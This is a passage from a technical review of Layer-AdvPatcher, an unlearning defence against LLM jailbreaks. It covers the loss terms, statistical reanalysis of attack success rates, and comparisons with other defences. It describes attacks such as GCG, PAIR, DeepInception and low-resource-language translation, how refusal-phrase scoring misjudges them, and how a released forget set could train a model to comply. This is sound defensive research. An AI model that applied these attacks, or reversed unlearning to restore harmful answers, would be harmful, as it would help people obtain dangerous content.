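Here θ₀ is the original model's weights, θ_bad is the harmful copy's weights, and *s* is the strength of the subtraction. In tests on four models trained to keep their medical ability, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% to 11.9% of the time against SKU, and 21.0% to 42.1% when the researchers unlearned the same 40,000 harmful examples directly. But when the smallest Llama model was trained to keep its mathematical ability, direct unlearning did better, with jailbreaks succeeding less than 1% of the time, compared with 6.4% and 8.5% for SKU. Training a harmful copy can help, but the benefit seems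 to depend on the rest of the training.

### The risk of releasing the data

A forget set for jailbreaks pairs harmful requests with detailed answers, and anyone who obtains it can train a model to give those answers by reversing the sign in the unlearning calculation. Even a small part of such a set could be enough, as the fine-tuning attack by Qi and colleagues showed. Ouyang and colleagues warn that others could misuse the dataset they released.

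## What does the unlearning step change in the weights?

Once the forget set is ready, Ouyang and colleagues train the chosen layers of the original model on it. The training lowers a single number, the total loss, which combines a forgetting term, a random-mismatch term and a regularisation term:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{fgt}} + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{rand}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

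The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much random mismatch and regularisation count compared with forgetting.

The forgetting term adds up the log-probabilities of the harmful answers:

$$L_{\mathrm{fgt}} = \sum_{(X',\,Y') \in D_{\mathrm{harm}}} \log P_\theta(Y' \mid X')$$

Here *X*′ is a harmful prompt with some tokens dropped, *Y*′ is the tuned copy's answer to it, and *D*_harm is the forget set. This sum lacks the minus sign used in ordinary training, so lowering the loss makes the answers less likely instead of more likely. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it amounts to climbing the ordinary loss.

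The random-mismatch term pairs the same prompts with unrelated harmless text, *Y*_rand:

$$L_{\mathrm{rand}} = -\sum_{X' \in D_{\mathrm{harm}}} \log P_\theta(Y_{\mathrm{rand}} \mid X')$$

The minus sign is back, so training makes the harmless text a more likely response to a harmful prompt.

The regularisation term compares the edited model with the original on ordinary text. At each position it computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

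$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \sum_{v} P_{\theta_0}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\theta_0}(v)}{P_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and θ₀ stands for the original weights. The term is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the edited model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the term is about 0.19. Each token's contribution is multiplied by its original probability, so the penalty is largest when the edited model gives low probability to tokens that were likely under the original.

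Each training step then changes only the selected layers:

$$\theta^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \theta^{(\ell)} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L_{\mathrm{total}}$$

where ℓ is a selected layer and η is the size of the step. Because the earlier layers stay as they were, the patch can't change how they interpret a request, only what the last few layers do with the result.

### The recipe and what the patch adds

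The three loss terms come from *Large Language Model Unlearning* by Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), who wanted a way to stop a model from giving harmful answers that takes little compute and works when a developer has examples of bad answers but none of good ones. Layer-AdvPatcher keeps their loss but uses data from self-exposure and updates only about two layers.

Yao and colleagues chose gradient ascent because it acts directly on the unwanted text and takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, it took about 2% as long as training on human preferences and left a similar share of answers harmful. They accepted that the method is crude, but argued that large language models have enough capacity to tolerate it.

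The training used harmful questions and answers from a public dataset, with TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, as the ordinary text. The results below are for harmful questions not seen in training. The usefulness score comes from a reward model, a separate model that rates answers. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Model and loss | Harmful answers | Share of distinct tokens in those answers | Usefulness on ordinary questions |
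|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, original | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| OPT-1.3B, forgetting and KL terms | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, all three terms | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 51.5% | 0.36 | −3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, forgetting and KL terms | 1% | 0.96 | −4.25 |
| Llama 2 7B, all three terms | 3% | 0.17 | −3.44 |

Harmful answers nearly disappeared, but the models mostly produced blank space or nonsense instead. Yao and colleagues credit the mismatch term with preserving usefulness, since it trains the model on grammatical sentences unrelated to the question. The usefulness scores support this, but with the term, Llama 2's answers to harmful questions were much more repetitive than without it, and its answers to ordinary questions were less similar to the original model's.

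The comparison also changes the weight of the forgetting term, not only the mismatch term. For Llama 2, that weight was 0.05 without the mismatch term and 2 with it. The recipe evidently needs a lot of tuning for each model. Ouyang and colleagues don't give their values for λ₁ and λ₂, so anyone rebuilding the patch from the paper alone would have to search for them.

The original recipe offers a practical lesson for the patch about when to stop training. On OPT-1.3B with gradient ascent alone, the loss on the harmful examples had passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful answers until about 1,000 batches. This is probably because the loss measures only the recorded answers, and the model still had other ways to comply. Yao and colleagues therefore kept training for three to five times as many batches after the loss had risen sharply.

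The ordinary text should have the same format as the harmful text. If the harmful examples are questions with answers and the ordinary ones are passages from books, the model can learn to change its behaviour based on format alone. The Layer-AdvPatcher paper's example of ordinary text is a sentence about Shakespeare, which could be an answer to a question or a piece of prose. If it is prose, the KL term may protect ordinary conversation less than intended.

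### Why the forgetting term has no floor

A single token is enough to show the problem. Suppose the harmful answer begins with "Sure", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.5. Its contribution to the forgetting term, using natural logarithms, is

$$\ln 0.5 = -0.69$$

After some training the probability has fallen to 0.01, and the contribution is

$$\ln 0.01 = -4.61$$

Cutting the probability of "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.01 improves the loss by 3.91. Cutting it by the same factor of fifty again, to 0.0002, improves the loss by another 3.91, even though the model already hardly ever produced the word. The logarithm of the probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so making the word rarer always improves the forgetting term. The other two terms can't fall below zero. They can counteract the forgetting term where it disturbs the text they protect, but they don't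 set a lower limit on it.

The pressure also grows as the word gets rarer. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the word's own score, before softmax, is

$$\frac{\partial \ln P(\text{“Sure”})}{\partial z_{\text{“Sure”}}} = 1 - P(\text{“Sure”})$$

where *z* is the score. At a probability of 0.5 the slope is 0.5, and at 0.01 it is 0.99. In ordinary training the same formula is a brake, because a word that is becoming more likely has a slope that shrinks towards zero. Gradient ascent runs in the direction in which the brake comes off.

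Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on the *TOFU* benchmark (2024), in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth training step, and results then deteriorated sharply. With larger shares, the model never met the benchmark's standard for forgetting, and its output degraded into gibberish. Adding ordinary training on the remaining authors did not prevent this. A developer can try to stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicted when to stop.

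This is hard to reconcile with the advice to continue training long after the loss has risen, but the two groups had different goals. *TOFU* counts unlearning as successful when the model behaves as if it had never seen the forgotten biographies, whereas Yao and colleagues accepted nonsense as long as it was harmless. General usefulness scores barely changed in the models that Ouyang and colleagues patched, so their training probably stopped well short of collapse.

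Gradient ascent is usually justified as reversing the training that put the knowledge there. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, rejects this because the result of training a large model depends on the path it took, and a few steps of gradient ascent don't retrace that path. It cites a proof by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that gradient ascent systematically fails to achieve forgetting in networks with far more parameters than they need. This theoretical objection matters less for a jailbreak patch. The original model was never trained on the harmful answers in the forget set, so there is no such training to reverse, and the developer only needs the model to stop producing text like them.

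### How NPO weakens the push

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, replaces the forgetting term with one that has a floor. It adapts a common way of training models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by keeping only the rejected answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

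The fraction is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, 𝔼 is the average over the forget set, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. As the answer becomes very unlikely, the fraction approaches zero, so the logarithm approaches log 1, or zero, and so does the loss.

The slope of this loss is the slope for gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

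$$W = \frac{2\,P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + P_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

The weight starts at 1, when the two probabilities are equal, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The figures below are for the word "Sure", with an original probability of 0.5 and β set to 1.

| Probability of "Sure" | Forgetting term | Push on its score, gradient ascent | NPO weight | Push on its score, NPO |
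|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

Gradient ascent and NPO start with equally strong updates, but by the time the probability has reached 0.01, the updates from gradient ascent are about 25 times as strong as those from NPO.

The weight depends heavily on β. With β at 0.1, the weight at a probability of 0.01 would be 0.81 instead of 0.04, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. But a real forget set contains whole answers, and an answer's probability falls much faster because it is the product of many token probabilities. If each of 50 tokens becomes half as likely, the answer's probability falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the weight drops to 0.06 even with β at 0.1.

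For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO, which is much slower. In their experiments, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining invented authors could make the model forget 10% of the authors and keep most of its usefulness. Layer-AdvPatcher uses plain gradient ascent, and switching to NPO would be a small change to one term. These results don't show whether the switch would make the patch better at stopping jailbreaks, since forgetting an invented author is quite different from resisting an attack.

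### Less compliance is not the same as refusal

Neither version of the forgetting term contains a refusal. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO doesn't require specifying what the model should answer instead. The same is true of gradient ascent. This is convenient for a developer without good example answers, but it means the replacement is whatever output was already likely under the model.

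The squeezing effect suggests that as gradient ascent makes "Sure" less likely, most of the lost probability moves to the most likely alternatives. If the top alternative is the first word of a refusal, the patched model may well refuse without being trained to, but if it is another way of agreeing, the model may just agree in different words. Further into a harmful answer, a refusal is rarely among the likely continuations, and making the expected words less likely there can lead to text that changes the subject or makes no sense.

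The effect of the random-mismatch term depends on what the random text is. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as meaningless, harmless text generated by a language model, but the example in their diagram of the method is an apology followed by a refusal. If most of the text resembles that example, the term amounts to ordinary refusal training, and some of the patch's effect would come from that training rather than from unlearning. If the text is meaningless, the patch teaches the model to answer harmful requests with irrelevant sentences.

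Yao and colleagues tried both random sentences and a fixed refusal on OPT-1.3B. With the refusal, 3% of the answers to unseen harmful questions were harmful, compared with 7% with the random sentences. They saw no significant difference overall. Still, a user who gets a refusal knows that the model won't answer, and a fixed refusal is easy to write. They also suggested detecting nonsense in the model's output and replacing it with a refusal, but that would filter the output without changing the weights.

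Later work puts the refusal into the loss explicitly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, argue that unlearning harmful answers is insufficient because the model would still not know how to handle the questions. Their method, Safe Unlearning, uses

$$L = \alpha L_{h} + \gamma L_{r} + L_{g}$$

where *L*ₕ is an NPO-style term that makes harmful answers less likely, *L*ᵣ makes a written refusal of each harmful question more likely, and *L*g trains the model to keep giving helpful answers to harmless questions. The numbers α and γ set the balance. This needs a refusal for every harmful example, but a language model can write those easily, so the saving that motivated the original recipe is now small.

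The change to the weights is probably closer to suppression than to deletion. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* concludes that methods based on gradient ascent work by distinguishing the target data from other text and suppressing the related output. A patch to two late layers seems especially likely to work this way, because it leaves any harmful knowledge in the earlier layers unchanged.

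### Which loss and which weights?

Ouyang and colleagues tested their choice of loss by replacing it with Gradient Difference. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes this as a simple baseline with two goals, forgetting one set of text and preserving what the model knows from another. It combines gradient ascent on the harmful answers with ordinary training on normal text:

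$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = L_{\mathrm{fgt}} - \sum_{(x,\,y) \in D_{\mathrm{norm}}} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where *D*_norm is the normal text. There is no mismatch term, and the model has to predict the normal text rather than match the original model's probabilities.

On Mistral, changing the loss raised the ASR on plain AdvBench requests from 7.69% to 60.58%, or from 8 of the 104 test requests to 63. That is about ten times the unpatched model's count of 6, which is odd because the training was meant to make harmful answers less likely. The edit may have damaged the layers enough to break the model's existing refusals. Or the model may have produced nonsense that the ASR counted as success, a mistake that checking answers against a list of refusal phrases would make. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

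The terms used alongside gradient ascent matter a great deal, but the comparison can't show which one is responsible because it removes the mismatch term and the KL term together. The KL term is a plausible candidate, since Yao and colleagues had found that it preserved normal behaviour best and that ordinary training on normal text did not preserve it well. However, *TOFU* classes both Gradient Difference and a version with a KL term as weak methods.

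The results for Llama-2 are much less dramatic, and two of them seem to be swapped. The paper reports an ASR for Gradient Difference of 62% against PAIR and 38.64% against DeepInception. But the other PAIR percentages for Llama-2 fit a test of 44 prompts, and 38.64% of 44 is 17, while 62% is not a whole number of prompts. If the two figures are swapped, they match those of the unpatched model. In that case, Gradient Difference had no measurable effect on either attack, and the original three-term loss did slightly better on PAIR (15 successes instead of 17) and slightly worse on DeepInception (35 of 50 instead of 31).

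Ouyang and colleagues also varied which weights they edited within the chosen layers. Editing whole layers gave the highest attack success rate, and editing the query and value matrices together with the input normalisation gave the best results. The input normalisation rescales the vector before attention, using one adjustable number for each of its 4,096 entries. In Mistral, these three components contain about 21 million of the 218 million weights in a layer, so a patch to two layers can change roughly 0.6% of the model.

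A smaller edit could plausibly work better because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. When it can change more weights, it can do more damage in the same number of steps, including to the refusals learned in safety training. But if the comparison used the same test prompts as the main results, using it to choose the better-performing edit would make those results look somewhat better than they should.

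The best combination leaves out the key matrices, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark about their importance. The design of attention may partly explain the conflict. Attention depends on how well queries match keys, so changing the query weights can achieve some of what changing the key weights would. The layer also computes its queries, keys and values from the same rescaled vector, so editing the input normalisation alters every key even though the key matrix stays the same. Testing the normalisation alone, and the query and value matrices without it, would show how much of the benefit comes from changing the keys indirectly.

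## Did the published patch reduce jailbreaks?

The patch made Mistral's answers to harmful prompts less harmful on average, but a larger share of attacks counted as successful. It had no clear effect on either measure for Llama-2. Ouyang and colleagues tested both models with and without the patch on plain harmful requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and on three jailbreak attacks.

| Model | Test | Harmfulness score, without → with patch | ASR, without → with patch |
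|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | AdvBench | 3.14 → 2.43 | 5.77% → 7.69% |
| Mistral | HEx-PHI | 3.00 → 2.59 | 17.24% → 23.79% |
| Mistral | GCG | 3.88 → 3.22 | 41.35% → 58.65% |
| Mistral | PAIR | 4.42 → 3.65 | 62.50% → 75.00% |
| Mistral | DeepInception | 4.22 → 4.26 | 100% → 98% |
| Llama-2 | AdvBench | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-2 | HEx-PHI | 1.18 → 1.17 | 0.69% → 1.38% |
| Llama-2 | GCG | 2.00 → 1.82 | 14.42% → 13.46% |
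| Llama-2 | PAIR | 1.95 → 1.75 | 38.64% → 34.09% |
| Llama-2 | DeepInception | 3.10 → 3.26 | 62% → 70% |

The attack success rate (ASR) rose in six of the ten comparisons, fell in three and did not change in one. The harmfulness score fell in seven, rose in two and did not change in one.

The published claims are more favourable than the ASR results. Ouyang and colleagues state in their abstract that the method reduces both harmfulness and ASR "compared to recent defense methods", and they claim on the first author's website that it reduces ASR by 25% compared with "modification-based" defences. The main table includes two defences that they class as modification-based, whole-model unlearning and SafeDecoding. Averaged over all ten tests, ASR was 38.2% with the patch, 35.6% with whole-model unlearning, 25.2% with SafeDecoding and 34.3% with no defence. The 25% figure may refer to harmfulness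 instead of ASR, since Mistral's harmfulness score on AdvBench was 21% lower with the patch than with whole-model unlearning and 22% lower than with SafeDecoding.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

Each percentage must be a whole number of successes divided by the number of prompts, so readers can work out how many prompts each test used. For GCG, 41.35% is 43 out of 104 and 58.65% is 61 out of 104. The DeepInception figures fit 50 prompts. The PAIR figures fit 48 prompts for Mistral and 44 for Llama-2, although the appendix mentions only 44. The HEx-PHI figures fit 290 requests, 40 fewer than the full list.

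A standard test for the difference between two proportions is

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the patch, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of prompts, and *p̄* is the success rate for all the prompts together. If the patch had no effect, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. For GCG on Mistral,

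$$z = \frac{0.5865 - 0.4135}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \frac{2}{104}}} = \frac{0.173}{0.069} = 2.5$$

This is the only change in ASR that passes the test. The rise on HEx-PHI for Mistral, from 50 successes to 69, just misses with a *z* of 1.95, and the rise on PAIR has a *z* of 1.3. The other changes are well within what chance could produce.

The GCG result is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the patch raised ASR on Mistral. With ten independent comparisons, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing at least one difference this large even if the patch did nothing. However, the test treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both versions of the model received the same prompts, comparing their answers prompt by prompt would probably be more sensitive, and might also take the HEx-PHI result past the threshold. There is no comparable evidence that the patch lowered ASR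 anywhere, since the three decreases were of one, one and two prompts.

Testing the harmfulness scores is harder because the table gives only averages, without the spread of individual scores. But scores between 1 and 5 can only vary so much. For a given average *m*, the variance is greatest when every answer scores either 1 or 5, which gives

$$\sigma^2 \le (5-m)(m-1)$$

The table below shows the largest standard error that this limit allows for the difference in each of the four tests where Mistral's score fell.

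| Test on Mistral | Fall in harmfulness score | Largest possible standard error | Fall divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.71 | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| HEx-PHI | 0.41 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| GCG | 0.66 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 0.77 | 0.34 | 2.3 |

All four drops exceed 1.96 standard errors even in this worst case, so they are unlikely to be due to chance differences between answers. This is the paper's best evidence that the patch does something useful, but it comes from a single patched copy of Mistral, and another training run might give a different result.

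The patched model was also far from safe. Its average score of 3.65 on 48 PAIR prompts means that at least 16 answers scored 4 or 5. For DeepInception, at least 32 of the 50 answers must have scored that high.

On Llama-2, the largest change in ASR was four prompts out of 50, and the differences in harmfulness are small enough to be due to chance. The AdvBench test could not have detected an improvement, because the model complied with none of the requests even without the patch. Sampling many answers to each request would be more informative. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 plain AdvBench requests 100 times each, at the default level of randomness in a popular program for running models. A judge model found at least one successful answer for half of the requests, while one of the researchers, who read the answers informally,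 put the figure at about 42%.

If each answer to a request has the same independent probability *p* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer in *K* attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If a patch halved *p* from 2% to 1%, a test with one answer to each of 104 requests would produce about one successful jailbreak instead of two, a difference that is impossible to tell from chance. With 100 answers per request, the probability of at least one harmful answer would fall from 87% to 63%. A patch for a model that already refuses most requests could therefore have a benefit that a test with single answers misses.

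### Why did ASR rise while harmfulness fell?

Whether the patch reduced jailbreaks depends on what counted as a successful jailbreak. Ouyang and colleagues most likely used the refusal-phrase matching that Xu and colleagues used for SafeDecoding. This is an inference from their paper, which reports the same pair of measures in the same format and takes its DeepInception template from SafeDecoding.

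The numbers rule out one obvious alternative, which is that an answer counted as successful when its harmfulness score reached some cut-off. Unpatched Mistral had an ASR of 100% against DeepInception with an average score of 4.22, so a score below 5 must have been enough. But on AdvBench, only 6 of its 104 answers succeeded, and the average score was 3.14. With a cut-off of 4, the other 98 answers could have scored 3 at most, and the highest possible average would be

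$$\frac{6 \times 5 + 98 \times 3}{104} = 3.12$$

That is slightly below the reported 3.14, and any lower cut-off would make the mismatch much larger. The researchers may have used a separate classifier, but it would have had to miss many answers that their own judge model rated harmful.

Phrase matching would explain the divergence because it treats some answers very differently from a judge model.

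| Kind of answer | Result by phrase matching | Likely harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Attack failed | 1 |
| Apology or warning followed by harmful content | Attack failed | 4 or 5 |
| Harmful content with no warning | Attack succeeded | 4 or 5 |
| Irrelevant or meaningless text | Attack succeeded | 1 |

On Mistral, the attack success rate (ASR) rose while the harmfulness score fell. This would happen if the patch replaced harmful answers that contain a warning with meaningless text.

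Unpatched Mistral apparently gave many harmful answers that also contained a refusal phrase. Even if all 6 successful answers on AdvBench scored 5, the 98 counted as failures must have averaged about 3.0, whereas plain refusals would have scored 1. The ASR of 5.77% therefore makes the unpatched model look much safer than it was. The SafeDecoding list contains short fragments such as "As an" and "I'm just", which can easily appear in an answer that complies. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) acknowledges that answers can include a phrase from its own list of 30 and still comply.

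Phrase matching can also count harmless answers as successful attacks. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the examples of a model that refuses in unusual words and one that outputs only a row of "#" symbols.

The effect on attack success rate (ASR) can be very large. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and compared phrase matching with a judge model that checked whether each answer was specific and convincing.

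| Attack on Llama-2 | ASR by phrase matching | ASR by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 34% | 18% |
| PAIR | 88% | 8% |
| DeepInception | 48% | 30% |

The biggest gap between phrase matching and the judge came from an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, its ASR was 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by the judge. In 31 of 50 selected answers from Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. The judge was more lenient on one persuasion-based attack, counting all 50 attempts on Vicuna as successful, compared with 46 by phrase matching. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their judge against human labels, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

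Another result suggests that some of the rise in ASR on Mistral came from irrelevant or damaged text. Switching to Gradient Difference greatly raised ASR on AdvBench, but the harmfulness score was 2.70, below the unpatched model's 3.14. If the model had only lost its ability to refuse, its harmfulness score would probably have risen above 3.14.

The rise in ASR also suggests that most of the text used in the random-mismatch term was meaningless rather than refusals. If most of it had been refusals, the patched model should have used more refusal phrases and ASR should have fallen.

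A less reassuring possibility is that the patched model agreed to more requests but gave vaguer answers, which a judge would rate as less harmful. Sorting a sample of answers into the four kinds in the table above would show how much each explanation contributes.

### Errors in the results

Several published figures can't be right, and two of the errors were already in the 2024 draft by Ouyang and colleagues. The table gives Llama-2 a harmfulness score of 0.15 against GCG when another model rewrites the prompt first, but the scale starts at 1, so this is probably a misprint for 1.15. Whole-model unlearning on Llama-2 has the same figures for PAIR and DeepInception, 3.14 and 62.00%. The PAIR entry must be wrong, since 62.00% of 44 prompts is not a whole number.

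The repeated entry affects the paper's conclusion that the patch does better than whole-model unlearning on Llama-2 in most settings. With the figures as printed, the patch did better only on GCG and PAIR, did worse on HEx-PHI and DeepInception, and tied on AdvBench. Without the faulty PAIR entry, its only advantage is on GCG, where 14 attacks succeeded, compared with 16 for unlearning. Correcting the entry would not support the website's claim, because no possible value for the missing figure would make the patch's average ASR 25% lower than that of unlearning.

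Some rows in the published appendix also have the GCG and PAIR columns swapped. A reader can usually detect the swap from the test sizes, because most percentages based on 104 prompts don't match a whole number of prompts out of 44 or 48.

The description of the GCG attack is also confusing. Ouyang and colleagues write that they generated the suffixes with gpt-4o-mini, but GCG normally needs a model's weights, and OpenAI doesn't release those of gpt-4o-mini. The researchers may have used a different attack under the same name, or used gpt-4o-mini for something else, such as judging the answers. The comparison between the patched and unpatched models can still be fair if both received the same prompts, but these GCG figures are hard to compare with results from other papers.

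### Did other defences do better?

Self-Examination, the filter that asks the model whether its own answer is harmful, beat the patch on both measures in nine of the ten tests and tied with it in the other, AdvBench on Llama-2. The table below gives the harmfulness score for the three jailbreak attacks, with the ASR in brackets.

| Defence | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, PAIR | Mistral, DeepInception | Llama-2, GCG | Llama-2, PAIR | Llama-2, DeepInception |
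|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 (41%) | 4.42 (63%) | 4.22 (100%) | 2.00 (14%) | 1.95 (39%) | 3.10 (62%) |
| Self-Examination | 1.24 (9%) | 1.69 (17%) | 3.02 (62%) | 1.23 (4%) | 1.00 (2%) | 1.06 (2%) |
| Rewriting the prompt | 2.61 (9%) | 2.92 (23%) | 4.36 (100%) | misprint (6%) | 1.23 (9%) | 2.86 (54%) |
| Whole-model unlearning | 3.91 (41%) | 4.40 (52%) | 4.16 (100%) | 1.86 (15%) | misprint | 3.14 (62%) |
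| SafeDecoding | 3.72 (39%) | 4.38 (71%) | 4.44 (100%) | 1.08 (1%) | 1.20 (7%) | 1.04 (0%) |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | 3.22 (59%) | 3.65 (75%) | 4.26 (98%) | 1.82 (13%) | 1.75 (34%) | 3.26 (70%) |

In the SafeDecoding tests by Xu and colleagues, Self-Examination reduced Llama-2's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 1.31, probably because the model often misclassified harmless answers as harmful. That is a strong reason not to use it on Llama-2, but Ouyang and colleagues found no overall loss of answer quality on Mistral.

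On Mistral, the patch had lower harmfulness scores than SafeDecoding in all five tests and than whole-model unlearning in four, which supports the claim that it outperformed them. But the other two methods barely changed Mistral's average harmfulness score over the five tests, which was 3.73 with no defence, 3.69 with unlearning and 3.74 with SafeDecoding. Ouyang and colleagues ran both methods with the settings recommended in the original papers, but Yao and colleagues had needed very different settings for different models to make unlearning work. The patch may have done better partly because its designers chose its layers and weights for Mistral but didn't adjust the other methods to that model.

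Some evidence suggests that SafeDecoding works less well on models with weak safety training. When Xu and colleagues applied it to Dolphin, a version of Llama-2 without safety training, the DeepInception attack still succeeded every time. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafeDecoding did much better than the patch against all three attacks in the table, and Xu and colleagues found that it increased the time per token by only about 3%.

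The results for undefended Llama-2 also differ a lot between the two papers. DeepInception succeeded 10% of the time in the SafeDecoding tests and 62% of the time in the Layer-AdvPatcher tests, although both used the same template. One possible reason is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. Xu and colleagues used Llama-2's standard system prompt, which tells the model not to produce harmful content, and they warn that system prompts can greatly affect the results. If Ouyang and colleagues left this prompt out, its one paragraph of instructions protected Llama-2 from DeepInception far better than the patch did. Testing the patched model with the standard system prompt would show whether the patch adds any protection in ordinary use.

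### Does the patch help when combined with other defences?

One of Ouyang and colleagues' arguments for editing weights is that Self-Examination and rewriting leave harmful content in the parameters. This matters most for downloadable models. But for those models the relevant comparison is between the patched and unpatched versions, and the patch brought no clear improvement on Llama-2. The paper also doesn't measure how much harmful knowledge remains in the weights after patching.

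They also recommend using a patch together with those methods, but their tests of combined defences give mixed results. Mistral with only Retokenization, which splits the words of a prompt into smaller pieces, had an ASR of 27.88% on AdvBench, and adding the patch reduced this to 7.69%. But patched Mistral had the same ASR without Retokenization, and unpatched Mistral with no defence had an ASR of 5.77%. The patch seems to have offset a problem that Retokenization caused, so a developer would do just as well to leave Retokenization out.

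Adding the patch to Self-Examination raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 0.96% (1 of 104) to 21.15% (22 of 104). The patch may have interfered with the Self-Examination filter, which, in the version Xu and colleagues tested, blocks an answer only if the model replies "Yes, this is harmful". The patch trains late layers against harmful answers that begin with words of agreement, which could make the model less likely to say "Yes" when it reads harmful text.

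But interference can't be the whole explanation. This kind of filter can only replace answers with refusals, so even if it never worked, ASR should have stayed at the patched model's own 7.69%. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the rise from 8 successes to 22. Either the combined test used different settings or the figure is wrong. Until someone repeats the test, developers have little reason to expect the patch to strengthen Self-Examination, and should check that the patch doesn't weaken it.

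No independent group seems to have retested Layer-AdvPatcher. In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared JPU with three other unlearning defences (Eraser, Safe Unlearning and CKU), but not with Layer-AdvPatcher.

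## Are the last layers the right place to edit?

The last layers are probably the wrong place to edit, at least when the edit trains a model to refuse. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) made the same edit at an early, a middle and a late layer of Mistral, and the late edit barely reduced jailbreaks. Their defence, LED, uses much the same late-layer signal as Layer-AdvPatcher but changes layers near the start and middle of the model.

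### How LED chooses its layers

LED first identifies "safety layers", the layers a model needs to refuse. Zhao and colleagues remove a run of consecutive layers, give the shortened model a plain harmful request, and lengthen the run until the model complies or its answers stop making sense. If the model still refuses without layers 3 and 4 but complies without layers 3 to 5, each of those three layers gets one point. The researchers repeat this from every starting layer and for every request, and the layers with the most points count as safety layers. These were layers 2 to 6 in Mistral and 4 to 6 in Llama-2, counting from 0. In all four models the researchers tested, the safety layers were mostly early ones.

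Removing a layer changes the model, so it gives better evidence of cause than a readout does. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that early layers also help a model understand its prompt, so a shortened model may comply because it no longer recognises the request as harmful. The test also used requests with no attack added, so it identifies the layers that ordinary refusal depends on, and a jailbreak may disrupt different ones.

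LED then gives each layer a toxic score, which differs from the score in Layer-AdvPatcher:

$$T(\ell) = \frac{P_\ell(t_{\mathrm{toxic}})}{\max_t P_\ell(t)}$$

Here *t*_toxic is the token that the model produced in response to a successful jailbreak, and the denominator is the probability of the top token in the layer's readout. If a layer assigns 0.6 to "Sorry" and 0.4 to "Sure", and the model then produced "Sure", the score is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Layers that average more than 0.5 become target layers. This method avoids a hand-made word list and uses prompts that do break the model. However, the last layer scores 1 whenever the model outputs its most likely token, so high scores near the end are almost guaranteed. The ratio can also be high when both probabilities are tiny. A layer that assigns 0.002 to its top token and 0.0015 to the toxic token scores 0.75.

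The exact calculation is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues call the same quantities both probabilities and logits, which are the raw scores before softmax. Raw scores of 10 and 9 have a ratio of 0.9, but the corresponding probabilities have a ratio of 0.37, which is on the other side of the threshold. The algorithm in their appendix also uses a different rule, which selects layers where refusal words score less than half as much as the top word. Many early layers would probably qualify under that rule, because their readouts rarely contain a sensible opening.

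In both Mistral and Llama-2, the target layers were 29 to 31, the last three. LED leaves their weights alone and trains other layers until the target layers read out a refusal:

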